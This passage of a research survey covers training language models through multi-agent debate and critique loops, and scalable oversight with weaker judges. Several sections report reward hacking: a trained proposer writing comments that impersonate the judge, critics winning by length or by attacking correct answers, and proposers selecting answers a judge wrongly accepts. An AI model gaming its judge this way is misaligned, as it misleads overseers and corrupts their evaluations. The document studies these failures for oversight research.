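A debate can supply training data without a teacher or an answer key if the answer the agents settle on is treated as correct. The trained model then answers alone, without a debate on every question.

In Debate, Train, Evolve, Srivastava and colleagues have several agents debate each question, then train one model on the results with reinforcement learning. An answer earns 2 points for matching the consensus and up to 0.5 each for correct format and brevity. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered word problems, one cycle of debate and training raised the accuracy of six models by 8.9 points on average. The trained models working alone beat three-agent debates by 2.4 points.

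Results elsewhere were less even. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4 points on ordinary word problems, and a second cycle added little or lowered accuracy.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called MACA. Three copies of a model debate, and their final responses become good examples if they match the majority answer and bad examples if they don't. Both teams tried three ways of learning from their debates: imitating the responses that reached the consensus, rewarding answers that match it, and preference training, which makes a majority response more likely relative to a minority one. The first three rows below come from Debate, Train, Evolve and the others from MACA. In every row, one model answers alone.

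| Model and test | Before | Imitation | Preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Plus | 42.0 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM-Plus | 61.8 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Plus | 68.6 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 | 29.7 |
| Llama 8B, word problems | 57.9 | 42.1 | 77.4 | 62.5 |
| Llama 8B, MathQA | 29.7 | 30.8 | 51.2 | 33.1 |

The teams disagree about whether rewards or preferences work better, but imitation came last in every row and often did harm. The comparison is useful because each method used the same debates. A model apparently learns more from the contrast between responses than from the winning ones alone.

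It is harder to say how much the *criticism* in these debates contributed. In Debate, Train, Evolve, leaving out the questions on which all agents immediately agreed lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on average. Those questions involved no criticism but were still good training data, if only because there were many of them. MACA provides better evidence that discussion helps. With preference training, Samanta and colleagues got larger gains from debates than from votes on independent answers in all eight combinations of model and test. On MATH, for example, Llama 8B gained 17.1 points from debates and 3.7 from votes. However, the debates used more computation because every agent answered twice.

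### When the consensus is wrong

A model that trains on consensus learns to give the answer its copies agree on. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the rest. If three copies answer independently and only one wrong answer is possible, their majority is right 89.6% of the time on the first half and 21.6% on the second. Training the model to give the majority answer every time would raise its overall accuracy from 55% to 55.6% but lower its accuracy on the hard questions. Another cycle would widen the gap between the two halves. On the question about the price, if three agents write "unchanged", training on their consensus would make their successor write it more reliably.

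On these tests, agents trained on the majority's answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true ones. With reward training, a team of Llama 8B agents scored 44.8% on MATH using majority labels and 48.6% using true answers. On word problems, majority labels did slightly better, 84.2% to 83.2%. One reason may be that the training also taught skills that don't depend on correct labels. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and the models learned to finish within the limit. Their 2-billion-parameter Qwen model began at 0.5% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where guessing would score 25%, so nearly all its answers must have been unreadable. Training on mathematics debates raised the score by 16.3 points, which still left it below guessing. The researchers report that gains persist without the limit.

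Agreement also becomes less informative. After MACA training, the same Qwen agents were unanimous on 43.4% of word problems, up from 13.4%. Their accuracy rose too, but a user who sees three agents agree can't tell how much of the agreement comes from better reasoning and how much from being rewarded for agreeing. Samanta and colleagues warn that the method needs a fairly competent starting model and may amplify that model's biases.

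### Where imitation is the better choice

Imitation has its clearest advantage when a model almost never gets the answer right by itself. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from their scores. At 0.1%, they all fail more than 99% of the time. A single expert solution shows the model what it would almost never have found. For this reason, developers often use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. In the Countdown experiment by Kim and colleagues, a small model learned much faster if it had first imitated worked solutions.

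Imitation can also win when the expert is much better than the learner. The theorem by Setlur and colleagues measures the shortfall from an expert that stays close to the original model. If that nearby expert answers 50% of questions and a distant one answers 90%, an imitator that ends up ten points behind the distant expert still beats a learner that matches the nearby one by 30 points. A good expert doesn't guarantee a win, since s1 lost even though its teacher was a stronger model. That is only one comparison, though, and the verifier in it helped choose every answer.

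Imitation also has an advantage when solutions vary little. When Setlur and colleagues sorted MATH problems by how much the model's solutions varied, imitation beat best-of-*N* on the group with the least variation. This agrees with the theory of Foster and colleagues, in which an expert who always does the same thing is easy to copy. Solutions probably vary less for filling in a standard form or converting units than for proving a theorem.

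Finally, feedback is only worth learning from if it is mostly right. A learner can exploit a trained verifier's mistakes, as in the toy task with large token budgets, and shuffled or inaccurate labels did little to help the simple controller. Critique fine-tuning still worked when about a fifth of its critiques contained errors. But where no one can check an answer and a skilled person can write a good one, as in literary translation, that person's examples may be the most trustworthy training signal available.

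## What makes a good critic, and how is one trained?

A critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones (detection) and write feedback that leads the proposer to a better answer (helpfulness). It can be good at either task and bad at the other.

In the price example, suppose the proposer answers "unchanged". One critic says this is wrong because a cut outweighs a rise, so the final price must be 20% lower. The verdict is right, but a proposer that follows the advice replaces one wrong answer with another. A second critic responds to every answer with "start from 100 and work out each change in turn". This advice would correct "unchanged", but the critic would also give it for the correct answer, 96, so its comments don't show which answers are wrong.

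### Scoring a critique by the revision it causes

CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark, counted a critique as good if its verdict on the answer was right. For *RealCritic* (2025), Tang, Li and colleagues had science and engineering graduate students read critiques of 100 solutions to competition problems. By CriticBench's standard, 81.3% of the critiques were good, but nearly a third of these (26.0% of all the critiques) reached the right verdict with a poor analysis, such as one that missed the real error.

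In the RealCritic benchmark, a model reads a solution, criticises it step by step and writes a corrected version. It is scored only on the corrected answer. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to questions from eight sets. Half of the solutions are right, so a model that changes nothing scores 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.6% and GPT-4o scored 55.1%.

These scores mix criticism with problem-solving, because the same model does both. GPT-4o answered 58.6% of the same questions correctly without a solution to look at, which is better than it did with one. Two of the six models clearly gained from having a solution. o1-mini gained more, rising from 59.3% to 65.6%, but its unaided score looks too low. It got only 68.1% on a set of school science questions where every other model got at least 86%, perhaps because the scoring program couldn't read some of its answers.

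Giving the critique to a separate proposer is a cleaner test, and it can also supply a training signal. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a critic write four critiques of each answer and a proposer write five revisions after each critique. A judge model then compared every revision with the original answer. The critique's reward is

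utility = average of (1 if the revision is better, ½ if they are equal, 0 if it is worse)

For comparison, they trained other critics on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B as the critic, averaged over five proposers. The first column of figures is utility as a percentage, and the others are the percentage of right answers after revision.

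| Critic | Utility | Word problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.8 | 58.1 | 25.4 |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Trained on preferred revisions | 84.3 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

Training the critic to write critiques that a judge liked lowered two of the three scores. Human readers were no better than the judge at predicting which critiques would lead to better revisions. They compared the revision-trained critic with each of three rivals on 200 answers. They preferred its critiques to those of the preference-trained critic by only 8.5 percentage points (wins minus losses), but to those of an untrained 70-billion-parameter model by 50.5. The revisions based on its critiques won by about 20 points in both comparisons. The readers thus rated the preference-trained critic's critiques well above the untrained model's, but the two led to about equally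 good revisions.

A critique can look thorough and still miss the error. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) includes an exchange about a number *z* that satisfies *z*⁵ = 1 but isn't 1. The question asks for *z* + 1/*z* + *z*² + 1/*z*², which is the sum of the four fifth roots of unity other than 1. All five roots sum to 0, so the answer is −1, but the proposer wrote 0. The critic responded with four headed points about showing steps more clearly and repeated the mistake in the last one. The proposer added steps and wrote 0 again. Only the next critique mentioned that the four roots sum to −1.

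The value of a critique also depends on the proposer that receives it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced small critics with larger ones on a writing benchmark while keeping the proposer and its first drafts fixed. A judge rated the larger critics' comments more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. When the researchers instead kept the critiques fixed and used larger proposers, the proposers followed the comments more closely and the revisions improved much more.

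### Why rewarding the revision leaves detection weak

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains critics for mathematics by reinforcement learning. The proposer answers, the critic gives a verdict and comments, the proposer revises, and a verifier checks both answers against an answer key. The proposer's parameters stay fixed, so only the critic learns. After training, the critic does not need the answer key.

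They first tried three rewards that depend only on the proposer's answers. One gave a point for a right revision, and another gave the change in correctness between the first answer and the revision. Both produced a critic that kept the proposer from changing right answers to wrong ones but did little to increase corrections of wrong answers. These two rewards behave alike because the first answer is already fixed when the critic writes, so subtracting its score can't change which critique earns the most. The third reward gave 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one. It led to more corrections but didn't reduce the number of right answers changed to wrong ones. With every reward, the critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

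An invented example shows how this can happen. A proposer is right 66% of the time. When the critic objects, the proposer repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones. The table shows the average rewards for three kinds of critic, and its middle column is also the accuracy after revision.

| The critic objects to | Reward for right revisions | Reward that favours repairs |
|---|---|---|
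| Nothing | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Everything | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.76 | 0.23 |

A critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones earns more by approving everything under the first reward and by objecting to everything under the second. Perfect detection would earn the most under both, but under the second it would earn barely more than constant objection. The second reward is also noisy, because a correct verdict earns nothing when the proposer fails to find the right answer.

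Xi and colleagues therefore reward the verdict itself. In the first stage of training, the critic earns a point whenever its verdict matches the verifier's, whatever the proposer does next. The second stage adds a point when the revision is correct, keeps a reward for the verdict, and penalises the critic for moving far from the first-stage critic. In one of their examples, the critics from both stages correctly judged an answer to be wrong, but the first-stage critic gave poor advice and the revision was wrong too, while the second-stage critic's advice led to the right answer.

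The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as both proposer and critic. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The last column is the percentage of correct verdicts on the competition problems.

| Critic | Competition problems | Word problems | AQuA | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Rewarded for revisions only | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
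| Trained in two stages | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The two-stage critic raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average, compared with 5.1 for the best critic whose reward depended only on revisions. Having two stages seems to matter less than having both rewards. With a 3-billion-parameter model, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on the competition problems by only one point (from 48.6% to 47.6%), since the second stage also rewards verdicts. Skipping the second stage lowered it by 2.7 points.

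One cycle, which takes three calls, also did better than voting. It scored 58.4% on the competition problems. Xi and colleagues compared it with a proposer they had trained directly by reinforcement learning. A vote over three of that proposer's answers scored 52.4%, and a vote over twelve scored 56.8%. Few of the untrained loops in earlier sections did this well against a vote. A separate critic wasn't essential, however, because SCoRe, a 2024 method that trains one model to correct itself, reached 56.5%, about two points less. Gains were also smaller elsewhere, such as 3.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B on word problems.

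### Training the proposer and critic together

If the usefulness of a critique depends on the proposer that reads it, it makes sense to train the proposer too. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains the critic first while the proposer stays fixed, then trains the proposer to make good use of that critic.

The researchers take their training examples from dialogues that they steer. At each turn, an agent writes one ordinary response, one after a prompt that contains the right answer, and one after a prompt that contains a wrong answer. From each response, the researchers run one more round of dialogue several times to estimate how often it leads to the right answer. If a steered response does clearly better or worse than the ordinary one, the two become a pair for preference training. This supplies good examples even on questions the agents would rarely get right by themselves.

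Estornell and colleagues also tested each trained agent with an untrained partner. On yes/no questions about a text, untrained Llama-3-8B agents reached 81.1% accuracy in an ordinary debate. A trained critic with an untrained proposer reached 83.4%, a trained proposer with an untrained critic 86.7%, and the fully trained pair 88.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the proposer, which was already more accurate before it read any criticism.

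Joint training can also lower accuracy. Gemma-2-2B scored 51.0% on MMLU after training, compared with 57.8% in an untrained debate, and a second round of training lowered several scores. Estornell and colleagues set aside some questions to check whether further training helps. They trained and tested each pair on the same kind of task, so they can't say how well the pairs would do on an unfamiliar one.

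Yuan and Xie train the proposer and critic on the same set of dialogues. They sample eight alternatives at each step, score an answer by whether it is right and a critique by whether the next answer is right, and use preference training on the better and worse alternatives. Before this preference training, both agents learn to imitate 381,000 examples of critiques and revisions written by stronger models. Repeated revision gained 5.0 points on MATH-500 with this imitation stage and 1.2 without it.

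That gain, from 58.2% to 63.2%, comes from a vote over five successive answers by agents based on Ministral-8B. A vote over five independent answers from the same proposer scored 59.2%. The independent vote used less computation, because the successive answers also required four critiques, but its four extra answers had added only one point. One model trained for both roles reached 59.6%. On the easier grade-school word problems, it did slightly better than the pair (90.4% versus 89.1%).

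In Yuan and Xie's figures for ten revisions, only the early ones helped overall. Over the first five, repairs amounted to 20.0% of all questions and spoiled answers to 14.8%. Over the last five, repairs amounted to 6.6% and spoiled answers to 8.0%. Yuan and Xie write that repairs consistently outnumbered spoiled answers, but this holds only for the early revisions.

Writing tasks have no answer key, so Kim, Khalifa and colleagues have a judge read the question, draft, critique and revision together. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the proposer acted on it and whether that aspect improved. The critic trains on these scores, and the proposer trains on revisions that beat its drafts. They take turns training so that the critic adapts as the proposer changes. A critic with 8 billion parameters trained this way was more useful than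 one with 120 billion parameters without this training. Alternating training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7.

### Do critics help most on hard problems?

A 2024 study by Xi and co-authors reported that critics helped most on hard problems. Newer results suggest that this depends on how one measures help, and that it doesn't hold for very hard problems.

Models correct a smaller share of wrong answers as problems get harder. Tang and colleagues gave models only wrong solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of them on grade-school word problems but 18.7% on Olympiad problems. Critique can still raise accuracy more on harder problems, because the proposer gets more of them wrong. If a proposer is right on 95% of easy questions, correcting 85% of its errors adds about 4 percentage points to its accuracy. If it is right on 45% of hard questions, correcting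 19% of its errors adds about 10 points, before subtracting any right answers that the critic leads it to change to wrong ones.

The trained systems gained most on problems of medium difficulty. The Critique-RL critic for Qwen2.5-7B added 12.7 points on competition problems and 12.1 on word problems, but only 2.0 on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions on which the proposer scored 19.4%. Yuan and Xie's pair gained 5.0 points on MATH-500, 1.3 on word problems and 1.2 on Olympiad problems. Neither team trained on the hardest sets, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the smaller gains there.

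### Critics that invent faults

A critic that always has to say something may report errors in correct work. This is easy to detect by giving it answers known to be correct, then counting how many it flags and how many the proposer changes as a result. RealCritic includes such answers. On its science and mathematics questions from MMLU, 50% of the solutions GPT-4o started from were correct, and 37.0% were correct when it finished.

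Yuan and Xie suspect that critics overanalyse easy problems. They compared their critic, which writes critiques, with a simpler one that only estimates whether an answer is right and sends a fixed message. Pairing a proposer with the simpler critic gave slightly better results on grade-school word problems (90.4% versus 89.1%), while written critiques gave slightly better results on MATH-500 (63.2% versus 62.0%).

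Reward design can discourage empty comments. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in posts with images, treats feedback that produces no visible improvement as neutral, so the critic gains nothing from generic remarks. The proposer can also learn to resist invented faults. In *ReCrit* (2026), a proposer answers science questions, receives supportive, neutral or opposing feedback at random, and answers again. Its reward depends on both answers, because a reward based only on the final answer can't distinguish a proposer that abandoned a right answer from one that never had it.

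### Critics that approve everything

Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics were often too agreeable to change the proposer's answer. Such a critic can still have a high detection score. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, a critic that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore report detection separately for right and wrong answers, or at least compare it with the proposer's accuracy.

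In Xi and colleagues' tests on TheoremQA, Qwen2.5-72B as proposer answered 21.4% of the questions correctly, so a critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.4% of the time. The three rival critics were right about as often, at 21.1%, 21.4% and 23.0%. The two-stage critic was right 46.6% of the time, which is much better but still far from reliable.

When the proposer was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the R1 family, the rival critics again scored close to its accuracy of 21.6%. Yet the proposer's accuracy after revision rose to between 29.0% and 29.8% with these critics, and to 30.4% with the two-stage critic. Most of that improvement probably came from having a second attempt.

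### Critics that give away the answer

A critic can also improve results by solving the problem itself and passing on the solution. Yuan and Xie told their critic to point out errors and not to worry about fixing them. But in one of their examples, about the perimeter of a hexagon, the critic gives the answer as 6 × 7, leaving only the multiplication to the proposer. On a yes/no question, any correct objection reveals the answer, so Estornell and colleagues' critic may have worked partly as a second solver on such questions.

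When a critic supplies part of the solution, the proposer's improvement is a poor measure of the criticism. This doesn't matter if only the final answer counts, although asking the critic directly would then take less compute. Yu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B critic advised several older Llama 2 models, and human readers often preferred its critiques because they contained concrete suggestions or detailed steps. Some of the large gain on word problems may therefore come from the critic's own problem-solving.

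Tang and colleagues built a check for a related shortcut. A second model reads each critique and looks for cases where the critic solved the problem before commenting, or named an error and then avoided it by writing a different solution. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the instructions, so the researchers left the check out of the standard procedure. But following the instructions doesn't show that the critique led to the correction. A stricter test would delete results and calculations from the critique and measure how many corrections remain, or compare the revised answers with the ones the critic gives when it works alone.

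### Pairs that learn to satisfy the reward

Rewarding a critic for good revisions can reinforce critiques that had nothing to do with them, because a capable proposer may improve its answer while ignoring the critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) guards against this by keeping a critique as training data only if the revision is right and the critique is relevant and useful. The judge in Kim, Khalifa and colleagues' method also checks for a connection between the critique and the revision.

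But a judge can be fooled, and the risk grows when both agents train on its judgments, because they may both drift towards whatever it rates highly. One way to detect this is to test the agents against a measure that wasn't used in training. Yu and colleagues trained with a Qwen model as the judge and tested with GPT-4, human readers and answer keys. Answer keys make cheating harder but don't stop the reasoning from getting worse, so Estornell and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the steps of the dialogue, which stayed as good as before training or improved.

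Reading a sample of critiques also helps, if the sample includes failures. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o check 600 critiques, and it judged the verdict correct in 96.2% of them. But they had chosen only critiques that led to a repair, which excluded false alarms and bad advice.

Pairing a trained critic with a new proposer tests whether the critic and its original partner had come to depend on habits that only they share. The trained critics still helped new partners, though modestly. Estornell and colleagues' critic helped an untrained proposer, and a 7-billion-parameter critic from Critique-RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%.

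## Does a critic help a judge who is weaker than the proposer?

In the loops described so far, a critique works if it improves the proposer's next answer. A critic can also write for a judge, who only has to accept or reject the answer. This is most useful when the judge is less capable than the proposer, as a person would be when checking the work of a very strong AI system. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a system scalable oversight. If the judge's verdicts also serve as rewards in training, every wrong answer the judge accepts trains the proposer to produce more like it.

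### The argument from a single flaw

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A solution may be too long for the judge to check, but one false step invalidates it. If an opponent points to that step, the judge only has to check that step.

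One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but can ask the proposer how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The critic picks out a wrong half, the proposer splits it again, and after about 20 splits only one number is left. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and whether the last number is prime.

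In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations can settle problems in NP, such as Sudoku, by checking one agent's answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger.

The argument holds only if the critic can find the false half and the judge can check the last step. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work only if the judge's ability was above some threshold. They left open whether people are above it, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, obfuscated arguments, which are so long and complicated that the honest side has no short reply. A critic may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step fails.

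Early experiments gave debate modest support. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated two-option questions from nine datasets. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer. But consultancy was a weak baseline, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

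A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than alone. They usually did when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro's result could have been chance, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better alone than when judging debates between copies of itself. Three rounds of debate helped no more than one.

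### Which judges gained in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer by letting agents argue for what they believed. The proposer wrote an answer and defended it. In debates, a critic, a copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples.

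The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict ("correct" or "incorrect"), F1 is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of such verdicts that are right and *R* is the share of such answers that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The table gives the change from consultancy to debate in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, among verdicts that were right.

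| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

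The critic helped in the first three pairs. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before. The changes in the other two pairs were small and could be due to chance.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's code treated any *s* of at least *n* as possible, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and accepted the code. When a critic pointed out the minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the minimum is 5, and rejected the code. In the failure, the critic correctly objected that a program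 gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the code handled this case separately, but it did not.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks objections instead of summarising them. Both conditions failed in the last two pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more. The researchers also describe a capability threshold that a judge must pass. This can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash gained from debate despite solving only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't gain. The threshold seems to concern the judge's ability to check objections, but with only five pairs, where it lies is a guess.

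A critic also helps less when the judge already does well alone. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between its own copies, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because it did much better without a critic than the original judge had. A simpler prompt also improved the original judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairs, the judges' final scores were within 3 points of the critics'. The judges may have followed the critic much of the time, though they usually did some checking. Following the critic works when it is honest, but would offer little protection against a deceptive one.

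### An objection to the measure

A commenter on the post argued that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts half of all answers at random scores 50%, while one that accepts 90% at random scores only about 40%. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it might score lower for that reason alone.

The researchers responded by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on this measure however often it accepts. Balanced accuracy still rose by 13.1 points for Opus, 14.0 for Gemini and 14.3 for Qwen, which answers the objection well. Ordinary accuracy rose less, by 10.9, 10.8 and 7.6 points.

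The same commenter objected that a critic free to agree is more like another grader than an opponent, and the researchers accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. They later added mathematics problems, on which gpt-oss-20B also did better with debate than with consultancy. But it did as well as with debate when it saw only the answer, without any defence or criticism, so the consultant's defence had probably misled it.

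### Answers selected to please the judge

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on answers chosen to influence it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 on 28 problems: programming tasks, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" was the solution's score.

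The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* of its *N* solutions at random and submitted the one with the highest score. A solution with rank *r*, counting up from the lowest score, is the one submitted with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

A proposer that draws 10 times at random from 50 solutions finds the one the judge scores highest 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic can also select, by picking the critique that lowers the score most.

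On the programming tasks without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, because the proposer was finding wrong answers that the judge accepted. On the grid puzzles, selection alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced this loss of accuracy on the programming tasks and also helped with the proofs. On the programming tasks and puzzles, a rebuttal raised accuracy further, and debate beat giving the proposer an equal number of extra thinking tokens. On the proofs, a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and the extra thinking worked better than debate.

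Selecting the most damaging critique did not reliably help more than using an ordinary one. The researchers call this result inconclusive because the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger. Selection did help on five of the ten programming tasks, where stronger critiques more often included a worked counterexample.

One such counterexample was wrong but still led the judge to the right verdict. The task was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from one sample. For a centre with two points around it, the formula gives 6. The critic confidently said the answer was 4, and the judge's probability that the program was right fell to zero. The true answer is 5: one move to reach a point, one to return, and three on average to reach the other. In another critique, the critic also calculated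 6, found no counterexample, and left the judge's probability at 59%.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics instead of selecting among finished answers, which is only a substitute for training. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic received the rest.

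Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and training on the true answers.

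The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. By the end of training, even critics instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so, because they earned more reward for attacking them.

In preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia's finding that an ordinary critic is enough. A long training run optimizes against a critic far more than picking the best of ten answers does, so a fixed critic may work at first and fail later.

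### When a rebuttal is worth having

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In the pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Arcadia, however, found that rebuttals helped on two of its three kinds of task.

Elasky and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy on given answers, while Arcadia measured how well the judge resists a proposer that selects answers the judge is likely to accept. A small improvement in accuracy can matter much more when the proposer selects answers this way. Suppose a judge who has read one critique accepts 5% of wrong answers, and a rebuttal would halve this. On a fixed set of wrong answers, the judge's accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%, which an experiment could easily miss. But if a proposer tries ten independent wrong answers, the judge accepts at least one 40% of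 the time without the rebuttal and 22% with it.

The critics also had different instructions. Arcadia's critic was never allowed to concede, so it attacked right answers too, and the rebuttal let the proposer defend them. The critic in the other study could agree with the proposer.

The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge's strength also matters. With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage, even though the proposer was being trained to win the judge's votes. A rebuttal did help when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Accuracy then came close to that of the normal judge with a single critique. Training the proposer to win votes therefore isn't enough to make a rebuttal useful. A capable judge may need only one critique, while a weaker judge can still be easy to mislead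 after reading it.

### Answers that nobody can check afterwards

All these experiments used problems with known answers, because the researchers had to know when the judge was wrong. Scalable oversight is meant for problems without an answer key. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many important tasks have subjective or vague descriptions, so a person has to judge the result. For example, no test suite can show whether a research plan is good, and a critic may have no counterexample, only an opinion that the judge finds more or less persuasive. Even a true objection can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that framing can affect how a person interprets truthful evidence.

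Even in mathematics, finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't always show whether the answer is right. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

Results with AI judges may not carry over to people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments in which 507 participants in total judged pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference. The gain is encouraging, but guessing would score 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. The debaters weren't trained against their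 judges, so these results don't show how people would fare against a system that had learned what persuades them.

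## Do critique loops work on research problems?

Most experiments so far have used questions with short answers, such as a number or a letter, which a program can check against an answer key. Research problems have no answer key. The proposer writes pages of argument, and two good attempts at the same problem may have almost no sentences in common.

### Why voting doesn't carry over

Majority voting requires answers that a program can match. Five samples on the price question may include "96" three times, but five proofs of a theorem are five different texts with the same conclusion, the theorem itself. A developer can still sample many proofs, but choosing one requires a critic to judge them.

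Critique also suits long arguments because their faults are often local, so the proposer can repair them without redoing the sound steps and risking new errors. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The whole proof is right 37% of the time. Five fresh proofs would include at least one correct proof 90% of the time, but someone would have to identify it. Now suppose a critic finds half of the wrong steps and the proposer repairs 90% of those. The proof is right 58% of the time after one round and 74% after two.

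A careless critic also does more harm when proofs are long. If it objects to 1% of sound steps, it raises about one false alarm each time it reads a 100-step proof. Some faults also involve the proof as a whole. For example, a proof may answer the wrong question, and repairing a single step won't fix that.

### A critic that has the solution

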